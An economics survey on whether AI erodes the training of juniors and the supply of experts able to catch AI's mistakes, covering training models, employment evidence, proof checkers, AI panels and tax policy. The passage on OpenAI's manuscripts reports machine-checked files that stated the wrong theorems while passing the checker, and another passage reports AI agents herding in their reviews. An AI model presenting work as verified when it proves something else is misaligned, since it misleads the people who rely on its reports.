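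Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, added an AI that can replace juniors whose knowledge is below a certain level. This raises the floor, because a junior now has to outperform the AI to be of any use. AI may also raise the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive. The expertise leverage ratio compares the two:

ratio = output of a fully trained graduate / output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI

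If the ratio is above e, training lasts as long as it did before AI and is at least as profitable for the firm. The firm was already giving away the knowledge a junior needs to produce 1/e of a graduate's output, so it loses nothing if AI makes that knowledge worthless. If the ratio is below e, AI also devalues knowledge the firm used to sell. Training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may make it unprofitable.

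The table adds such a floor to the original model, with invented numbers for three law firms.

| | Output of a trained lawyer | Output of a novice who just beats the AI | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | – | – | 10 | 368 |
| Complex trials | 160 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 589 |
| Company mergers | 160 | 80 | 2 | 6.9 | 555 |
| Standard contracts | 110 | 80 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 255 |

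Suppose recruiting and supervising a junior costs each firm 300. The trial firm gains from AI because its trained lawyers are now much more productive, while the AI can do only the simplest work. The contracts firm stops hiring juniors because it can recover only 255. The mergers firm has a ratio below e but still earns more from training than it did before AI. A ratio above e therefore guarantees that training remains at least as profitable as before, but firms may still train juniors when the ratio is lower.

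Shorter training is not a loss in itself. Juniors at the mergers firm learn everything in seven years instead of ten, because the firm can no longer profit from holding back so much. This assumes that firms can teach as fast as they like. A surgeon who needs ten years of practice to become competent will still need ten if the hospital stops delaying her.

At the contracts firm, the junior would pay the missing 45, since she would produce 110 a year for herself after her training. She can't, because she has no savings and nobody will lend to her. The firm and the junior would both gain if she could pay, so their loss is a failure of lending rather than an externality. Anyone else who would have benefited from her ability to spot the AI's mistakes also loses, and that loss is an externality.

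The contracts firm could also stop training juniors and hire experienced lawyers from its rivals. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that this can't work for a whole industry, because if no firm trains juniors, there will eventually be no experienced people left to hire.

Nobody has measured the ratio for any profession. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), a company would have to compare the output of a highly trained person using AI with the output of the AI alone. Any measurement could soon be out of date, because both outputs change as AI improves.

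The model also assumes that AI takes over the easiest work first, so that a junior who keeps learning eventually overtakes it. Garicano calls this point the supervision threshold, because she needs to know more than the AI to correct its mistakes. If AI did the hard tasks and beginners could fix its errors, firms would have to train people differently. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) describes the risk that lawyers will supervise AI without the judgement to notice when it is wrong. Such lawyers would be supervising AI before reaching Garicano's threshold.

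### Learning from weaker experts

Training can get worse even if every junior keeps a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models people as novices in the first period of their lives and experts in the second. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Each working expert employs more than one novice, and the weakest experts employ none, so the best methods spread and output grows from one generation to the next.

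Novices would pay for a place with a top expert if they could, but they have no savings and can't borrow, so the most they can do is work for nothing. (In real firms, very long hours for modest pay come close to this.) The best experts therefore have more willing novices than places. Ide mentions that the consulting firm McKinsey accepts 0.6% of its applicants, though presumably many of those it rejects are unsuitable.

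In Ide's numerical example, AI takes over some of the novices' tasks, and the number of novices each expert needs falls from 1.7 to 1.2. There are as many novices as experts, so the top 59% of experts employ all the novices before the change, and the top 83% do afterward. Nobody loses a job, but some novices now learn from experts who weren't good enough to employ anyone before. When those novices become experts, they pass on what they learned.

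| Periods since the change | Output compared with no change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |
| 5 | 30% lower |

Output jumps at first because machines do the automated tasks better and because more experts can now work. But growth falls from 30% per period to 10%, and the loss compounds.

Whether the early gains outweigh the later losses depends on how heavily future output is discounted. Ide's example corresponds to ten-year periods and a discount rate of 4% a year. At that rate, automation makes the total value of present and future output about 17.5% lower, before counting the cost of the machines. At 5% a year, it would make the total 7% higher. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about automating junior work, but doesn't show that doing so is always harmful.

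A top expert who replaces a novice with a machine considers the extra output but not everything the novice would have gained and later taught to others. If novices could borrow, they could offer to pay for their positions, and the expert would keep the positions worth more than the machine. Because novices can't borrow, experts can automate too much even when each makes the most profitable choice.

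The harm also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Ide shows in an extension that automating work that teaches novices nothing does not weaken training. A junior who no longer photocopies documents probably loses very little. Each novice may also get more attention when there are fewer per expert. The main model leaves this out because in it every novice learns everything the expert knows.

Some evidence suggests that it matters whom people learn from. Ide cites a study of a large American company by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues (2026). Younger engineers there got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Paul Oyer (2006) found that economists who finished their doctorates in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. Neither study was about AI, and the effects Oyer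 found may partly reflect advantages of a prestigious first employer other than good teaching.

### When the best experts can teach more people

AI could also let the best experts take on more juniors. Suppose a partner in a law firm has time for one large case, which needs four juniors. AI then does half of the juniors' work, so each case needs only two. If a case also takes 60% less of the partner's time, she can run 2.5 cases and train five juniors. If it takes 40% less, she can run about 1.7 cases and train just over three.

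She trains more people only if AI cuts her supervision time per case by a larger percentage than it cuts the number of juniors per case. This is hard to achieve. If her time is the sum of the time she spends on each task, then removing half of the juniors' tasks saves at most half of it, even if the AI needs no supervision. For her to train more people, AI must also make the juniors' remaining work quicker to supervise, for instance by catching their routine errors before she reads it. When the condition holds, more novices learn from the best experts and growth speeds up.

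New kinds of junior work can have the same effect. Ide's example is the electronic spreadsheet, which took over clerks' arithmetic but also gave junior analysts new work, such as auditing complex formulas. Checking AI output could become this kind of work. Garicano suggests that firms might hire fewer juniors and train them by going over the AI's output with them. That would teach juniors to find the AI's mistakes, as long as someone involved can already find them.

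### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare employment across age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for anything that affected a whole firm. Experienced workers' employment remained stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces people's work rather than assisting with it. Pay changed little.

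By June 2026 the gap had widened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Because the gap is relative to those peers, it isn't the share of jobs that disappeared. If the peers' employment had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean an actual fall of about 11%. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

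Seyed Mahdi Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) compared firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't, using data on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms, according to Brookings. Ide reports that junior employment at the adopting firms fell by 9% relative to the others, while senior employment was unaffected. Garicano (2025) notes in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that the fall came mainly from slower hiring, not layoffs, and that promotions of existing staff rose. So juniors who already had jobs may have moved up faster while fewer newcomers were hired.

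Higher interest rates could also explain the fall in entry-level hiring. American rates began to rise in 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often cut hiring when borrowing becomes expensive. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect overall employment but don't seem to explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. However, a firm under financial pressure might still cut junior computing staff first for reasons unrelated to AI.

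Many companies also hired too many people in 2021, and some of the later decline may be a correction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the result when they left out technology companies, and they found a similar one when they left out jobs that people can do from home. These tests make overhiring less likely to explain the whole gap, but other industries could have overhired young office workers too.

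Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has a different weakness, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A company that already planned to employ fewer juniors may have been more interested in AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger's result would then partly reflect such plans rather than the effect of AI.

Studies using other data have produced different results. Ide cites Johnston and Makridis (2025), who found that younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that those data were too coarse to detect the decline. Research in Brazil found that AI displaced young workers in administrative jobs but helped those in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that chatbots had spread widely and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings. Earnings can hold steady while firms stop hiring beginners, so the Danish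 result doesn't rule out a fall in junior jobs.

 

AI probably accounts for part of the American gap, but the decline may be partly temporary. Ide describes a model by Guido Friebel and colleagues (2026) in which AI changes how many juniors firms want per senior, leading to hiring freezes and then swings in hiring. For example, suppose a firm has 100 juniors who each stay five years, so it hires 20 a year. If AI reduces the number it needs to 80, it hires nobody in the first year, so hiring falls by 100% although the need for juniors has fallen by only 20%. The firm then goes back to hiring 20 a year until five years after the freeze, when no juniors are due to leave and it again hires nobody. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026, which a single short freeze would not explain.

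### Jobs are not the same as learning

Even a precise count of junior jobs would not measure how much juniors learn. One firm may employ ten juniors who pass on AI drafts without understanding them, while another employs five who go through the AI's mistakes with a partner every week. The second firm probably produces more future experts. Brookings points out that a memo a junior wrote with a lot of help from AI can look the same as one she wrote alone, so employers can't easily tell from the work how much she has learned.

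Novices need practice as well as mentors to become experts. In Ide's main model, a novice learns equally well from any amount of routine work, as long as she works beside a good expert. Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues (2026) instead study how automation and new tasks affect what workers learn by doing, and how workers become managers. If workers learn by doing, automation can reduce the supply of experts even when every junior keeps the same mentor.

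Nobody has measured whether AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, but the employment studies don't track where people go when they fail to get a job at a leading firm. Researchers would need to follow individual juniors across employers, find out who supervised them, and test years later how well they work without AI and how many of its mistakes they catch. They couldn't use a firm's size or prestige to measure the quality of its teaching, because a small firm isn't necessarily a worse place to learn.

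## Will the shortage of expertise correct itself?

If firms stop training lawyers, good lawyers will eventually become scarce and expensive. Young people will then have more reason to enter the profession, and firms will have more reason to teach them. Computers may also take over so much of the checking that society needs fewer experts. Either change could end a shortage without government help, and a government that acted too soon might pay to train people for work that no longer exists.

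### Why it pays more to be informed when few people are

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) analyses how scarcity rewards knowledge in a financial market. Traders in the model can pay for research on a risky asset. Those who pay will buy the asset when the research is favourable, which pushes the price up, so the others can learn something from the price for free. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and the first trader to do some research could make a profit. The market therefore settles where some traders pay for research and the price reveals only part of what they learn. This requires something besides research to move the price, such as random changes in how much of the asset is for sale, because otherwise everyone could work out the research findings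 exactly from the price.

When fewer traders do research, the price reveals less, so research gives a bigger advantage. Each informed trader also has more uninformed traders to profit from. Traders stop switching between the two groups when both do equally well, which happens when

uninformed traders' uncertainty / informed traders' uncertainty = e^(2ac)

Here uncertainty is the variance of the part of the asset's return a trader still can't predict, c is the cost of research, and a measures how strongly traders dislike risk.

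Suppose, with invented numbers, that research can reveal half of the variance in the return. Each half has a variance of 1, a is 1, and the standard deviation of the supply is 0.2. The model then gives these results:

| Cost of research | Traders who are informed | Discoverable variation the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.35 or more | 0% | 0% |

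The same mechanism could protect people who can catch AI's mistakes. If most traders follow the same AI, its errors distort prices, and a trader who can spot those errors earns more from them when fewer others can. But the table also shows that once research costs more than about 0.35, it isn't worth buying even if nobody else does, so everyone stays uninformed. AI may push professions towards that threshold by making training harder to pay for.

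A small number of experts isn't necessarily a bad sign, though. If research in the example revealed 95% of the variance instead of half, at a cost of 0.2, the informed share would fall from 20% to 9%. The price would still reveal 97% of what there was to discover, because the remaining experts would trade so confidently on what they knew.

### How much expertise does the market protect?

Grossman and Stiglitz note that they haven't examined how much research would be best for society. Their traders can at least profit from what they know by trading on it, but most people who find a mistake can't. In the example of the thousand clinics, checking the diagnostic tool costs a clinic 10 and saves it 5. That saving doesn't rise when fewer clinics check, because a clinic can't charge the others for what it finds.

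Suppose the clinics that found the fault could charge the others and share the payment. If they could collect less than 2.5% of what the others saved, clinics still wouldn't check. At 9.4%, about 368 clinics would check, the number a planner would choose. If they could collect everything, all thousand would check in the hope of a share, which is far too many. A market can therefore produce too little expertise or too much, depending on how much of the benefit the finders can collect.

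People sometimes find ways to profit from a discovery. Someone who found a serious fault in a listed company's AI could bet against the company's shares before publishing the finding. Her profit would depend on how far the shares fell, which may have little to do with how many people the discovery protected.

### Why higher pay works slowly

Higher pay can attract students within a year, but it can't turn them into experts that fast. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, each of whom trained for ten years and then works for 40, so that 25 retire and 25 newcomers qualify every year. If AI then makes the profession look hopeless and nobody starts training, nothing seems wrong for ten years, because earlier students are still qualifying. After that, the number of experts falls by 25 a year.

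Suppose pay rises only when a tenth of the experts have gone, in year 14, and the higher pay then attracts 50 students a year, twice the old number. The first of them qualify in year 24, when only 650 experts remain. The profession doesn't get back to 1,000 until year 38.

A real profession would probably recover faster than this. Some experts would put off retirement, AI tutors might shorten the training, and some students would see the shortage coming. But a student who starts today has to guess whether, in ten years, AI will still make mistakes that she can catch. Given how fast AI is improving, she could reasonably choose another career even if experts' pay had already started to rise. High future pay also doesn't help a beginner who can't borrow against it.

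### Can employers still recognise skill?

Pay can reward expertise only if buyers can tell who has it. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how people can demonstrate a hidden ability by doing something that is easier for those who have it. Suppose an able programmer is worth 100 to an employer and a weak one 60. Writing an application tailored to the job takes effort equivalent to losing 10 in pay for the able programmer and 50 for the weak one. If employers pay 100 to people who send such applications and 60 to everyone else, the able programmer writes one and ends up with 90 instead of 60. The weak one doesn't, because she would end up with 50 instead of 60.

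Now suppose AI writes an excellent application for anyone without effort. Employers can't tell able programmers from the others, so they pay everybody the average, which is 80 if half of the programmers are able. If becoming able takes effort worth 20, training used to leave a person with 70 instead of 60. Now it takes the same effort and earns her nothing extra. As people stop training, average ability falls towards 60 and pay falls with it.

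*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this reasoning on Freelancer.com, where programmers send short written proposals and bid for small jobs. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a programmer as much as lowering her bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Programmers who put more effort into their proposals were also more likely to complete the work successfully. Once language models were common, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job.

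They then simulated the same market without written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able programmers were hired less often partly because they tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't win on price when employers had little else to go by. The combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. But the simulation holds everyone's skill fixed, so it leaves out the people who would stop training because skill no longer paid.

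More recent evidence suggests that employers at least partly adapt. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it gave some workers a tool that wrote applications for them. In the latest version of the study, from November 2026, they report that the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by an employer fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and being contacted rose by 22%. Over the five months after the tool appeared, they found no change in how many people employers hired, what they paid or how many jobs were finished.

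But reputation may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and the other traits employers could see explained only about 3% of the differences in programmers' ability. Cui and colleagues also warn that reputation favours people with an established record over newcomers. If AI has already reduced the number of junior jobs, relying more on past work would make it even harder for newcomers to get started.

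A job application is an unusually easy signal of skill to fake, but AI can't help a candidate who has to find the errors in a document while the employer watches. Employers can therefore still detect skill, but somebody has to pay for a better test, whereas employers used to learn something from the application for free.

### Reputation, insurers and enthusiasts

A professional's results could also earn her a reputation for catching AI's mistakes, but this takes longer when the AI makes fewer of them. Suppose the AI gets 1% of cases wrong, and that a good checker catches 80% of the errors while a poor one catches 40%. After 2,000 cases, each will have seen about 20 errors. An employer who trusts anyone who caught at least 12 of them will reject a good checker 1% of the time and accept a poor one 6% of the time. If the AI gets only 0.1% of cases wrong, the same comparison takes 20,000 cases,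 which may be more than she sees in her career. The employer also has to learn about the errors that nobody caught, or the poor checker's record will look clean. If someone competent writes a test with 20 planted errors, the employer could use it to tell the two apart in an afternoon.

Insurers see many more cases than any one employer and pay for some of the mistakes, so they have a reason to want good checks. If a single insurer bore all the losses at the thousand clinics, it would save 20,000 by exposing the fault and would pay for 368 checks. If ten insurers each covered a hundred clinics, each would save only 2,000. None would want more than 138 checks in total, and each would prefer the other nine to pay. Insurers also count only the harm people can prove and claim for. A fault in a widely used AI would bring claims from all their customers at once, so they might exclude such losses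 from their policies instead of trying to prevent them.

Some people would keep learning whatever it paid, out of curiosity or loyalty to their profession, and in the knowledge-collapse model a few of them are enough to keep general knowledge from disappearing. But they choose subjects that interest them, and probably fewer would audit hospital software as a hobby than study astronomy. Robbins proposes permanent positions in which senior practitioners would audit an AI's output in their field and turn the failures they found into new standards and training material. These positions would suit people who care about their field, but Robbins says the role doesn't exist yet, and employers would have to create it.

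### What a proof checker can replace

Society may also need fewer experts, because machines can already do some kinds of checking better than people, most clearly in mathematics. A formal proof states every step in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it then doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The check is independent because the checker doesn't share the model's errors.

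Proofs that a computer can check save experts a lot of time. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and mathematicians spent months verifying it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checkable proof, which ran to 13 million lines of Lean.

Computers can now check results that no mathematician has worked through. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. Roughly, the conjecture is that some polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof came with a Lean version of about 73,000 lines and that no mathematician had checked the proof when the company released it. OpenAI's proof also came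 with a formal version. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the companies published about four hours apart and that their proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and nobody can yet explain why the argument works. But Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had come across, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). People can therefore be sure that a theorem is true without having the expertise to understand its proof.

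### Has the machine checked the right thing?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and asks for a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will accept the proof. The company should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Someone who understands the task has to notice the omission.

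In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open mathematical problems and withdrew three of them for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Novaknown reports that about 38 of the company's 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, didn't state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed to prove. These files had still passed the checker, so a reader who relied on it alone would have trusted them.

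In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct describes having Claude write formal proofs about cryptography. The company found that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review carefully over dozens of rounds. For a full cryptographic protocol, that can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. It was still much easier than verifying every argument by hand. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, likewise say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove.

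This work doesn't always have to start from scratch. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used a definition from Lean's shared library that mathematicians had reviewed before the proof existed. One careful review can serve everyone who later uses the same definition, so a few experts may be enough. But those experts still have to learn which definitions are right. Mathematicians have so far learned this partly by working through proofs, and it isn't clear how well they will learn it if machines do all the proving.

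### A hundred and twenty-three software libraries

In software, Anthropic avoided much of the work of writing statements by asking Claude to prove a property that every program should have, namely that no input can make it crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from a Google project that tests them for crashes with vast numbers of automatically generated inputs.

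The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Reading them at one line a second, for eight hours every working day, would take about 25 years. The work also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian technology report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No realistic number of human experts could have checked this much code so thoroughly.

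The proofs cover only 239 entry points for the tests, inputs of less than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They therefore don't guarantee that the software is safe in general. They also mostly don't show whether the software does what its users want. For example, a banking program could show customers one another's balances without ever crashing.

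Programmers call this kind of fault a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break the unwritten rules for how a program should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best, so AI can help here too. But finding some logic bugs doesn't show that none remain, and somebody would have to write those rules down before all such bugs could be ruled out.

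Sometimes people have already agreed on exactly what a program should do, so a machine can check all of it. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that Linux's version of zlib, a data compression method, follows its published standard, which engineers had agreed on long before.

### When there is nothing to prove

No such standard exists for the best treatment for a particular patient, the right wording for a contract or the right level for a tax. People in these fields have to learn from results, which may come late, come rarely or be open to dispute.

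Suppose an AI recommends a drug that seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 2,000 people has only an 18% chance of seeing a case, and might not connect the harm with the drug if she did. About 30,000 patients would have to take it to give a 95% chance of at least one case. A health service that pools its records can reach that number, so medicine can eventually correct many of its mistakes, but it still needs people who can design the comparison and interpret the results.

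A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble for ten years, and most contracts never come before a court. When one does, the judgment settles who has to pay, but lawyers may go on disagreeing about whether the clause was a mistake. If an economy does badly after a government follows an AI's advice on tax, the advice may have been wrong, or the economy might have done even worse without it. Nobody can rerun the same years with a different tax to find out.

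Software can still check parts of this work. It can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists, that a dose is within the approved range, or that the figures in a budget add up. These checks free experts for harder questions, but a bad argument can pass all of them.

### Can AI systems check one another?

Where no mechanical test exists, a firm might ask several AI systems to review one another's work. This is cheap, but the reviewers may follow one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by repeating a well-known 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

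The new experiment used 168,480 AI agents based on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could not see what others had recommended. The rest acted one after another in separate groups of 720, and saw how many recommendations each song already had. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

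Agents who saw the counts made different choices from agents of the same model who chose independently. When the songs were in random order, this shift was about nine times as large as the shift among people in the original experiment. When popular songs came first, it was about four times as large, and for all 13 models the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did.

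Groups of people also corrected their herding more reliably than groups of AI agents. In 15 of the 16 human groups, the songs' popularity moved closer to their independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. Popularity among the AI agents did not move consistently in that direction. This fits the laboratory finding that people trust their own evidence more than cascade theory predicts.

The comparison with people is approximate because the people listened to songs, while the agents read lyrics. Each group of agents also used a single model. The experiment didn't measure errors, since taste in songs has no right answer. More capable models herded less, and one of them, GPT-5, came close to the human level of herding when popular songs were at the top. Today's strongest models may therefore do better than the average in this study, although herding less didn't guarantee that a group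 would correct itself.

A firm can prevent this kind of herding by collecting each AI's verdict without giving it access to the others. But models share some errors even when they answer separately, so a large panel of AIs can be little more useful than one.

AI reviewers are much more useful when they can back up an objection with something easy to test. If one AI claims that another's program has a fault, it can supply an input that makes the program fail. Anyone can then run the program on that input, without having to trust the reviewer or count how many others agree with it. But when a panel of AIs finds nothing wrong with a legal opinion, the client has no such test and can't tell whether the opinion is sound or the reviewers all missed the same flaw.

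### Which fields can correct themselves?

A shortage of expertise is most likely to correct itself where errors show up quickly and whoever finds them can profit from doing so, or where a machine can do the checking.

| Field | How errors come to light | What could correct a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, and software with a precise standard | A machine checks every step | Proof checkers, with a few people to review the statements |
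| Financial markets | Prices and profits, often within months | Higher profits for those who stay informed |
| Freelance coding and similar short jobs | The client tries the result | Reputation, though newcomers may struggle to build one |
| Common medical treatments | Pooled results from many patients | Large hospitals and insurers that gain enough from checking |
| Rare diseases, complex legal advice and public policy | Late, seldom or never beyond dispute | Mainly people who keep checking for reasons other than pay |

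Tasks within a single profession can fall on different sides of these boundaries. A hospital can let software check its doses and still depend on a specialist to notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit. Fields can also move up the table, as cryptography is doing now that companies can afford formal proofs.

In the fields in the bottom row, a shortage may not even make good judgement more expensive. Clients who can't tell sound advice from advice that only looks sound won't notice when sound advice becomes scarce, so they have no reason to pay more for it.

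## Should governments tax, subsidise or limit AI advice?

In fields where a shortage of expertise doesn't correct itself, a government could pay people to check AI, tax the use of AI, or limit how accurate AI advice may be.

### Paying for checks

In the example of the thousand clinics, a check costs a clinic 10 and saves it 5, so no clinic checks. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 would make checking worthwhile. A corrective, or Pigouvian, payment equals the benefit that a choice brings to other people. The last check a planner would order, the 368th, is worth 5 to the other clinics, so the corrective payment is 5.

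Because all thousand clinics face the same costs, a subsidy that persuades one to check persuades them all. The last 632 checks are not worth their cost, and they raise the government's bill from about 1,840 to 5,000. The government should therefore offer the subsidy to only about 368 clinics, which it could choose by lottery. It wouldn't need a limit if costs differed enough. For example, if the part of the cost that a clinic doesn't get back ranged evenly from 0 to 10, a subsidy of about 3.9, open to everyone, would attract the 390 or so clinics for which that part is lowest. That is also the best number of clinics to have checking.

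The government could buy fewer checks, about 100 on average, if the clinics checked one after another and stopped as soon as one exposed the fault. But this would take longer, and patients would keep getting wrong answers in the meantime.

The government could also offer a prize for finding the fault, split among the clinics that find it. A prize of about 1,890 would lead 368 clinics to check, at the same expected cost as the subsidy. A clinic could collect the subsidy for a careless check, but it must find the fault to win the prize. However, the prize pays nothing for a careful check that finds no fault, even though that result would also be useful to other clinics.

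### When does a tax on AI use help?

A tax on the diagnostic tool would not make any clinic check it, because the clinic would owe the tax whether it checked or not. A high enough tax would make clinics give up the tool, but they would then lose its benefits. A small tax could still fund the subsidies, since 1.84 per clinic would pay for all 368 of them.

Taxing AI use makes more sense if people who stop using AI start finding things out for themselves. That happens in Le's example, where only 12% of people find their own answers although 38% would be best. Suppose the government charges people 0.07 for asking the AI and pays 0.11 to those who find the answer independently. According to the model's equations, 38% then do so, the charge covers the payments, and everyone's payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.81. In practice, though, people could copy the AI's answer and still claim the payment.

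### The case for taxing cognitive debt

In *Cognitive Debt*, Shuchen Meng argues for a tax on AI use that rises as society becomes more dependent on AI. Each person in the model has cognitive capital, which is her ability to reason and check without AI. She also has cognitive debt, which is AI-assisted work that she couldn't reproduce, verify or correct herself. The two change as follows:

next year's capital = capital × (1 − rate of forgetting) + learning from unaided work + gains from practice

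next year's debt = debt × (1 + growth rate) + new unverified work − debt cleared by practice

The debt does her no harm while the AI works well. When the AI fails or can't do a task, her output falls in proportion to her debt. Because people rely on the same systems, many of them lose output at the same time.

People in the model judge the risk of such a crisis by how often they have seen one, so they worry less after every quiet year. The table uses invented numbers to show how their estimate can fall while the true risk rises. Capital starts at 1, shrinks by 4% a year and gains 0.02 from unaided work. Debt starts at 0.2, grows by 10% a year and gains 0.05 from new AI use. People first put the yearly risk of a crisis at 10% and lower their estimate by a tenth after each quiet year. The true risk is 1 − e^(−0.1 × debt/capital).

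| Quiet years so far | Debt relative to capital | True yearly risk | Perceived yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 14.6% | 3.5% |

In the full model, people who feel safer also delegate more, which makes the risk rise faster. Even a crisis may not reverse this, because people who have to keep up their output with weaker skills may respond to an AI failure by using more AI.

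These beliefs follow a simple adaptive rule and are not fully Bayesian. As Meng acknowledges, someone who understood how dependence creates risk would not necessarily feel safer after a quiet year. Debt also grows largely because the model assumes that old gaps in understanding grow by themselves. In the table's example, debt would rise from 0.20 to 0.52 in ten years even if nobody used AI. Practice could clear these gaps, but the proof that dependence keeps rising leaves practice out.

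Meng identifies three externalities. Each person's AI use makes a general crisis more likely. It also reduces society's shared capacity to verify AI output, because she learns less. And it raises the standard of output by which employers judge everyone else, which pushes others to use AI too. The proposed tax adds these together:

tax per unit of AI use = increase in expected crisis losses + value to others of the learning it displaces + competitive pressure on others

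The third part is the most doubtful. A worker who falls behind her rivals loses something, but the rivals' customers gain from the extra output, so her loss alone doesn't show that society is worse off.

The tax would be higher when a few companies dominate the AI market, since their failures would affect more people. It would also rise during quiet periods. Meng compares this to rules that make banks build up extra capital in good times. But voters would probably see the least need for the tax during quiet periods.

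### What could a tax office measure?

To set a tax, subsidy or limit, a government would have to know how much cognitive debt and cognitive capital people have, and nobody measures either. Meng suggests approximating them by the overall share of work done with AI. But the same amount of AI use can build skill or replace it. For example, one student might have an AI quiz her for an hour, in a session that uses 20,000 tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use. Another might copy a finished answer of 500 tokens. Under a tax on tokens, the first student would pay 40 times as much, although only the second is avoiding the work.

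Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a corrective tax needs a base that records can verify, that tracks the harm closely and that the taxpayer can reduce. They say a tax on tokens or on access to outside models would miss firms that run their own models, and might encourage other firms to do the same. A tax on rented computing power would miss firms with their own data centres. A tax on data centres' electricity would cover both rented and in-house computing, but companies could avoid it by moving their computing to another state or country.

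Firms' overall use of AI is easier to measure than their dependence on it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which proposes an automation tax to address the harm from layoffs, points out that a tax authority can demand reports, inspect payroll records and audit purchases. These checks would show that a hospital had bought a diagnostic AI, but not whether its doctors could still work without it.

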